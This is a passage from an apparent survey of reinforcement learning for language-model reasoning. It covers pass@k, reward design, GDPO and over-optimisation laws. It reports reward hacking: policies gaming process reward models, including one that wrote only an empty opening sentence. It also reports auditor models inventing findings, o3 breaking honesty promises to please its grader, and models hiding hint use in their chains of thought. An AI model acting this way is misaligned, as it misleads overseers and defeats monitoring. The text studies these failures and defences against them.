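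Chen and colleagues argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls. They found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but that the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. More convincing evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the team updated the policy only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

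The stage of training matters too. When Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its pretrained state, its pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. Some of the early rise could come from the model learning to present its answers properly, since Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the answer raised their base model's scores on every benchmark. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but only sharpened a model that had already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts may be too few to show a loss, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement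 learning.

The largest reported expansion used solutions from a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a few teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, 20 problems at a time. They then applied GRPO, and repeated the whole process three times. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since the new solution methods may have come from the teacher.

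Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activations detected planted arithmetic errors equally well throughout. They interpret this as sharpening. But pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. A model could also learn a new method without getting better at representing arithmetic errors.

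Sharpening is therefore well documented for ordinary training that rewards correct answers, but a model with a lower pass@k at large $k$ may still have learned something new.

### Rewards for variety

The most direct remedy is to score a group of attempts by its best member. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the algorithm gives each pair the reward of its better member. If only one response is correct, all three pairs containing it get a reward of 1, so its average is 1. Each wrong response shares one of its three pairs with the correct one, so its average is 1/3. If three of the four are correct, as in the pen problem, every pair gets 1, so all four responses have the same average and the policy learns nothing from them. Training therefore shifts towards hard problems.

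The gradient shows how far:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

With $k = 64$, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 34, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets 0.08. But the formula changes only how much each problem counts, so within a problem the update still favours the most common correct method. The formula also cannot help when every sampled attempt fails. Chen and colleagues cite Yu (2025), who argues that pass@k works better as a diagnostic than as a training objective.

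Their own method, Bayesian boundary gating, uses the same weight but estimates $p$ from eight responses, allowing for the uncertainty in a small sample. With $k = 256$, about 97% of the weight falls on problems with no successes. Wrong answers receive a reward of −1, without GRPO's group normalisation, so even groups with no correct answers produce an update, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely. In the main experiments, which used $k = 16$, the method raised pass@1 on MinervaMath from 24.4% to 37.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 80.9% to 81.1%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions. GRPO had higher pass@1 than this method on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME.

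Stopping training earlier also helps. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench rose by only 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Another approach favours rare correct answers within a problem. One simple version divides the reward among correct responses that use the same method:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]}{m_i}$$

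Here $m_i$ is the number of correct responses in the group that share response $i$'s method. Suppose a fifth solution to the pen problem, E, correctly uses the price of one pen. A and B would get 0.5 each and E would get 1. C would also get 1, because its answer is correct and no other response makes the same mistakes. A developer could instead favour correct responses to which the policy gives a low probability, which avoids sorting responses by method. But every extra token lowers a response's probability, so this would favour long solutions unless the developer corrected for length.

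A third design multiplies quality by distinctness. If distinctness is the share of other responses that use a different method, A and B each score 2/3, while C and D score 1. Multiplying these by the length-adjusted rewards from the previous section (0.85, 0.60, 0.82 and 0) gives 0.57, 0.40, 0.82 and 0. C overtakes A to rank first, while D gains nothing from being different because its quality is zero.

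The result also depends on how the developer measures distinctness. Counting shared words would reward paraphrases of the same solution. A language model can sort solutions by method, but this takes more computation and the model can make mistakes.

Zhou protects existing variety instead of rewarding it. His method samples eight responses to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, it replaces the reward for that problem with a KL penalty that holds the policy close to the base model. In three training runs on Omni-MATH, the method outperformed GRPO on both pass@1 and success over many attempts.

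### Weights, gates and constraints

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_n r_n$$

Suppose that, for the pen problem, a developer adds 0.2 to the length-adjusted reward of any solution whose method no other solution uses. The table shows the result, followed by two corrections. The first gives the bonus only for a correct answer. The second also multiplies the total by the score of the solution's worst step, assumed here to be 0.9 for A and B and 0.2 for C.

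| Solution | Length-adjusted reward | With bonus | Bonus only if correct | Times worst-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, C gets the highest reward and D gets some reward despite its wrong answer. The bonus also raises the group average above 0.60, so training now makes B less likely, although B is correct and sound. Requiring a correct answer removes D's reward but still leaves C with the highest. The worst-step score moves C below the average and B above it, but only if the grader gives a low score to C's false step, 12 ÷ 3 = 6. If it gave that step 0.9, C would get 0.92 and still have the highest reward.

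Making one reward conditional on another is called gating. Zhao and colleagues point out that most rewards for short reasoning have the form

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \gamma R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy and $R_{\text{len}}$ the reward for brevity. A constant $\gamma$ gives a weighted sum, while setting $\gamma$ to zero for wrong answers gives a gate.

Gates are useful because weights can fail when one aim is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning the length reward almost every time, and its accuracy fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that halving the weight on length barely changed how many AIME responses exceeded the limit. Only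 a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight relaxed the limit steadily, as intended.

A gate has a cost of its own, since it gives no signal on problems where every answer is wrong.

The third option is a constraint. Instead of choosing a price for each token, the developer sets a target, such as an average of 80 tokens, and lets training find the price:

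$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda n, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar n - B)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the response's length, $\bar n$ the average length in the batch, $B$ the target, and $\eta$ a small step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. The four pen solutions average 95 tokens, so with a target of 80 the penalty rises. It falls again once the average drops below 80. The same method can enforce a minimum level of accuracy or variety. The brevity reward that Lee and colleagues proposed is similar, since it weakens when accuracy drops.

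A constraint on average length still allows some very long responses if others are short. If the target is unattainable, the penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs correctness. Under GRPO, the size of $\lambda$ also has no effect in groups whose answers are all correct, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

### Normalising each reward separately

That division also causes a problem when rewards are added together. Suppose each response can earn one point for correctness and one for length. If the two responses in one group total 0 and 1, and the two in another total 0 and 2, GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. The response that achieves both aims gets no more credit than the one that achieves a single aim. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes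 that a reward that varies a lot can also dominate the sum, even if the developer meant the others to matter.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises the results across the batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before this step, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

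GDPO still leaves some responses tied. The GDPO paper gives an example in which three responses each have a total reward of 1, two because they satisfy the first reward and one because it satisfies the second. It says that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages, but with equal weights, each response's two normalised rewards add up to zero.

With separate normalisation, it also matters whether weights are applied before or after normalising. Suppose the pen solutions receive one reward for correctness and another of 0.2 for a distinct method. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.2, so variety counts as much as correctness. Using the population standard deviation, A and B get −0.42, C gets +1.58 and D gets −0.73. If the 0.2 is instead applied after normalisation, as $w_k$ is in the formula, A and B get +0.38, C gets +0.78 and D gets −1.53.

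Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool use, averaging five runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses were correctly formatted. Zhao and colleagues had dropped the same division successfully, but they used a single reward that combined correctness and length.

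GDPO beat GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks. The table gives AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
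| GRPO, length reward gated by correctness | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward gated by correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate mattered as much as the normalisation. With the plain length reward, all three models ended up less accurate on AIME than before training, with either algorithm. On programming tasks, with a third reward for code that runs without errors, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed similar shares of the tests, but the GDPO models' programs ran without errors more often and their responses exceeded the length limit less often.

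### Reporting a trade-off as a curve

A single score can hide which aim a method has sacrificed. Reporting pass@k at several values of k, as Zhou does with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, helps show whether a method has sacrificed variety. If the trained and original models' curves cross, the trained model does worse than the original when given more attempts than at the crossing point.

A developer with two aims, such as accuracy and length, can train the same starting model with several weights or targets and plot each result as a point. The useful points are those on the Pareto frontier, where no other point is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the table above, only the two GDPO models are on the frontier. The plain version keeps almost every response within the limit, while the gated version is more accurate. The untrained model is off the frontier because gated GDPO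 beats it on both measures.

Zhao and colleagues also report accuracy per token, but this ratio is a poor substitute for their frontier because a model with low accuracy can score well by using few tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model reaches 72.8% accuracy with 2,454 tokens, which is 2.97 percentage points per 100 tokens. A model with 30% accuracy and 1,000 tokens would score slightly higher, at 3.00.

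The points also need error bars. The 2.3-point difference between the untrained model and gated GDPO amounts to less than one of AIME's 30 questions, and repeating the training could change which models are on the frontier.

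## When the model learns to please the grader

A trade-off curve is informative only if accuracy is measured with a check that was not used as the training reward. When the grader is imperfect, the reward can keep rising while the solutions get worse. This happened when policies padded their solutions, which raised the sum of the step scores.

### What counts as over-optimisation

Let $\hat R$ be the average score that the grader gives the policy's responses, $R$ their average true quality, and $s$ the amount of training. Over-optimisation is the stretch of training in which

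$$\frac{d\hat R}{ds} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dR}{ds} < 0$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it the same way and describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is a broader term, since a policy can earn reward in unintended ways while $R$ stays flat or rises.

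Noise in the grader does not normally cause over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which a response's score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

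With equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting for high scores therefore improves the responses by less than the scores rise, but it does not make them worse. A fall in $R$ must have another cause, such as errors with a less regular distribution, or a policy that has begun to write text unlike anything in the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the grader may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

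Over-optimising against the grader differs from overfitting to the training problems. A policy that has memorised its training problems does badly on new ones, and the grader gives it lower scores on them. With over-optimisation, the score can stay high on new problems while true quality falls even on the training problems. Testing on new problems with the same grader therefore detects overfitting but can miss over-optimisation completely.

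Finally, the developer may have chosen the wrong goal. A check for the number 8 measures exactly what its designer specified, and solution C to the pen problem passes it. A more accurate check for the same number would not help. Human labels can also have this fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### The laws for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

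To measure over-optimisation, the OpenAI team needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

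The team used best-of-n sampling and PPO, the latter mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The team measured how far each method moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 samples gives a divergence of 5.9 and a $d$ of 2.4.

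The true reward, counted from the starting policy's level, fitted these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much true reward the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the grader's failures reduce that gain.

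The reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the peak reward.

| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
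| True reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose under reinforcement learning $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. The true reward peaks at a distance of 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20, where the gain is 1.8. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the peak would be at a distance of 10.3, or a divergence of 106. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the formula for the peak distance, a modest error in estimating it causes a large error in predicting when to stop.

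The team chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it cannot be right close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak in true reward to a higher divergence. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged much more than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

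### How far the laws apply to reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from instruction-following tasks. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and saw similar curves in WebGPT, a question-answering project. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The true reward was GPT-4's choices between responses. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, did about as well as the formula, so the logarithm is not firmly established.

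Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy can usefully move when the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons. They proved that the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible responses, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because a policy close to its starting point can select only weakly among responses. The second arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of the rest. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further adds risk without raising the limit on the gain.

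More data therefore improves safety only slowly. In the simplest version of the law, the gain grows with the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much data supports about 1.6 times the divergence and 1.25 times the gain. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

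The prompts in those experiments included mathematics and code, but the true reward was again a larger reward model's score rather than the correctness of an answer. The team also optimised with best-of-n and by reweighting the starting policy's responses, not with PPO or GRPO.

Reasoning may behave differently, for two reasons. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, but both earlier formulas eventually fall without limit, so neither can hold far beyond the peak. KL divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, so a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens reaches a divergence of 10 if the policy drifts by only 0.001 per token. A threshold measured on short answers is therefore a poor guide to long ones. An older result does show the rise and fall that the formulas predict. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers chose worse solutions to GSM8K problems once the pool exceeded 400 solutions. That peak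 corresponds to a distance of 2.2 and would put $\alpha/\beta$ at about 4.5, although one peak is not enough to confirm a formula.

### Two process reward models under pressure

In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested what happens when a process reward model supplies the only reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, once with each of two graders. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score. Neither rule adds up the step scores, so padding alone could not raise the reward.

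| Grader | Reward | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence, with no solution |

With the Qwen grader, every response ended up as the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the harmless openings in the PURE and uPRM runs, this sentence contains no mistake for the grader to find.

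The Skywork result needed more investigation because the policy was still writing what looked like solutions. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know how much of the higher score came from the wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not seen in training, and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. For example, "compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "add the initial three numbers together". If the gain came from the content of the reasoning, the score should stay about the same.

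The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the original 0.395 gain. The researchers attribute this share of the gain to style.

The other 57% includes anything that survives rephrasing, such as a longer argument or a confident but false claim, and accuracy had hardly moved, so it doesn't measure better reasoning. The 43% is uncertain too, because the comparison includes no score for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, and some of the drop could come from the rephrasing itself. In a separate test on ProcessBench solutions, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests this effect is small, but that test used a larger Skywork grader and ordinary solutions.

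The same test showed that the scores depended only loosely on the problem. When the team changed the numbers in a question but not the solution, the Qwen grader's score fell by 0.85 on average and the larger Skywork grader's by 0.45. When they removed the question, the scores fell by only 0.07 and 0.20. Both graders' scores seem to depend considerably on whether a solution is internally consistent, regardless of the question.

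A serious limitation of the training runs is that the policy was too weak for the problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter general model solves almost no AIME questions, and with so few correct solutions to reinforce, raising the grader's score without solving the problem was nearly the only way to earn more reward. An accuracy of 3–4% is about one AIME question, so the Skywork run had hardly any accuracy to lose. It is therefore clear evidence of reward hacking but not of over-optimisation. PURE's runs are better evidence of over-optimisation, because they began with policies that could solve many of their training problems and still ended with rising reward and falling accuracy.

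### Which defences have evidence behind them

The KL penalty is the most common defence, but its measured benefit is small. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At any given distance, it raised the small reward model's score without measurably raising the true reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

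A KL penalty can also be too small to matter. If a policy always writes the same response, its KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that response's probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the empty opening sentence and stops once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always does this has a divergence of 9.2. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.09, while the grader's score is close to 1. A coefficient large enough to prevent this behavior would also hold back useful changes that are equally far from the starting policy.

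Stopping training early works if the developer has a separate measure of true quality, but they need to check it often, because one of PURE's runs broke down within about five training steps. DeepSeek's brief use of reward models at the end of R1's training is a cautious form of early stopping. Stopping early can only preserve the best policy that training has already produced. In the Skywork run, no stopping point would have given an accuracy above 4%.

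Ensembles of graders are promising, but there is little direct evidence on how well they work for reasoning. The developer trains several graders and uses, for example, the lowest of their scores, so that a response has to score well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models because their two graders failed in different ways, but they did not train a policy against the combination. Such a combination could well work against the empty sentence, which gives a grader that estimates the chance of success very little information. It would not help with a mistake that all the graders share, and graders trained on similar data are likely to share some.

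Retraining the grader on the policy's latest responses has a stronger theoretical case. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$, and trains a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same law and the distances add up, the total is

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

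The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the true reward at a distance of 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. The peak would also be $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. This cannot hold for large $k$, because the law breaks down at short distances. Gao and colleagues calculated this from their law and left the experiment to others. Retraining should not help with ordinary noise, which affects $\alpha$.

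Results on reasoning tasks are more discouraging than the formula. In the uPRM experiments, another grader removed one exploit, but the policy found a new one. Fresh labels help only if they cover the new exploit, and the policy keeps changing during their collection.

Sometimes it is better to change what the grader has to judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they used a pass-or-fail reward with targets that had a behaviour planted in their instructions, the model learned to report conclusions it had not established.

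Comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find, because false alarms became common without them. When these targets made up half the training, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Both changes reduced the reward for invented findings. The agent's task had no worked solution to check, so it is uncertain how well the approach would carry over to grading mathematics.

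An exact check of the answer has the best record for reasoning, as R1-Zero's long training run showed. The evidence for combining this check with a learned grader is weaker. The combination stabilised PURE's main runs but did not reliably protect the uPRM runs. Counting the grader's score only when the answer passes the check is safer than adding the two scores, because a wrong answer then gets no reward.

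### Whether training teaches models to seek reward

A policy can learn any of these exploits without representing a grader, because training reinforces whatever scored well, as the empty sentence did. But a capable model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

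Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A better grader does not help, since even a perfect one would give both models full reward. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model can act on beliefs about what the grader rewards without writing them down.

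Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed a model's beliefs and observed its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If each copy does what its grader rewards, its belief about the grader must be outweighing its belief about the leadership. The team kept this information out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve it there, or recognise a test and respond with whatever it thought the testers wanted.

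They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
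|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% does not show that believing the grader rewards completion made it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents that said so also described a leadership that wanted the task completed.

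A later version of the model might simply learn more from documents. To check this, the team used 14 programming tests and documents about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across the tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the differences changed comparatively little. They should have changed more if the late version had just learned more from every document. The strength of the trend varied considerably from test to test.

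Højmark and colleagues also used the method to compare OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to exploit faulty programming tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. So learning one kind of reward hacking seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

The growth during training was seen in a single run of one company's model. The first attempt to reproduce it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026), found no such growth in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the two results may both be right. But they do rule out the idea that any amount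 of training on checkable answers produces a reward-seeker.

The variety of the training tasks may explain such differences. *Physics of RL* analyses a simplified mathematical model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a policy trains on 10,000 responses spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind has 100 chances to be reinforced, while working out what the grader rewards can succeed on every kind and has up to 10,000. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between the conditions where it wins and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

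That model is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced a way to quantify such arguments, called trait selection decomposition. It describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it on several training set-ups. Developers need such measurements because the standard fix for a policy that has learned a narrow shortcut is to train it on more varied tasks, which would encourage the most general shortcut if the hypothesis is right.

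## Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

If a model acts on beliefs about its grader, its chain of thought is the natural place to look for them. What a reader can learn from it depends on three properties that discussions of transparency often treat as one. Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow and check it, faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a program it wrote cheats on its tests.

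A policy that had memorised the price of 12 pens could still write out solution A's working, which would then be legible but not faithful. Something similar happens in real models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of reasoning models to predict whether a model would call a tool. The classifier could sometimes predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the model towards the other decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

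A second policy actually counts groups of three and multiplies by 2, but it records these steps in a private shorthand. Its reasoning is faithful but illegible. Whether it is monitorable depends on the monitor, since a program that had learned the shorthand could read it.

A third policy has to write a program that prices any number of pens. Its chain of thought omits almost everything about the program's design but includes the remark that the tests only cover 12 pens, so the program can always return 8. This record is very incomplete, but it contains what a monitor needs to detect the cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a harmless example in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that also knows this can still follow the work. They therefore consider complete faithfulness too strict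 a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* similarly treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not a narrative of everything the model did.

Validity is a fourth property, separate from legibility, faithfulness and monitorability. A policy that memorised the answer can write the same valid text as one that solved the problem by A's method, though the text is faithful only for the policy that used the method. Solution C is invalid, but it would be faithful if the policy that wrote it really took 12 ÷ 3 to be 6 and then added 2.

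| Chain of thought | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's steps, added to a memorised answer | Yes | No | Not for memorisation | Yes |
| A's method, in private shorthand | No | Yes | Only with the key | Yes |
| Sparse notes that mention the shortcut | Yes | In part | Yes, for cheating | Little to check |
| A's steps, by a policy that used them | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the method | Yes |
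| C's steps, by a policy that used them | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the method | No |

A process reward model can measure only the last column, because its input is the text and not the computation behind it. Two policies that write the same text therefore get the same score, even if their computations differ. A perfect grader of validity would give full marks to A's steps when they accompany a memorised answer, and low marks to an honest version of C. Checking the final answer does not measure faithfulness either, since *RFEval* (2026), a faithfulness benchmark, found that a correct answer was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

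### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness works as follows.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

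If the hint changed the answer but the chain of thought gives only other reasons, the chain of thought omits something that affected the answer. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, because its explanation of how the model used the hint can still be wrong.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in April 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including one claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For potentially harmful hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints more often than earlier models without reasoning training. Claude's unfaithful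 chains of thought were longer than its faithful ones, averaging 2,064 tokens against 1,439.

The team also tested whether outcome-based reinforcement learning would improve faithfulness, hoping that a model trained to use its reasoning more effectively would also report it more fully (Crouse, 2025, *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*). Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, the reward favoured wrong answers that matched planted hints. Models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases, and some wrote long justifications for the wrong answer. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the chain of thought mentions the hint, so it does not directly encourage disclosure.

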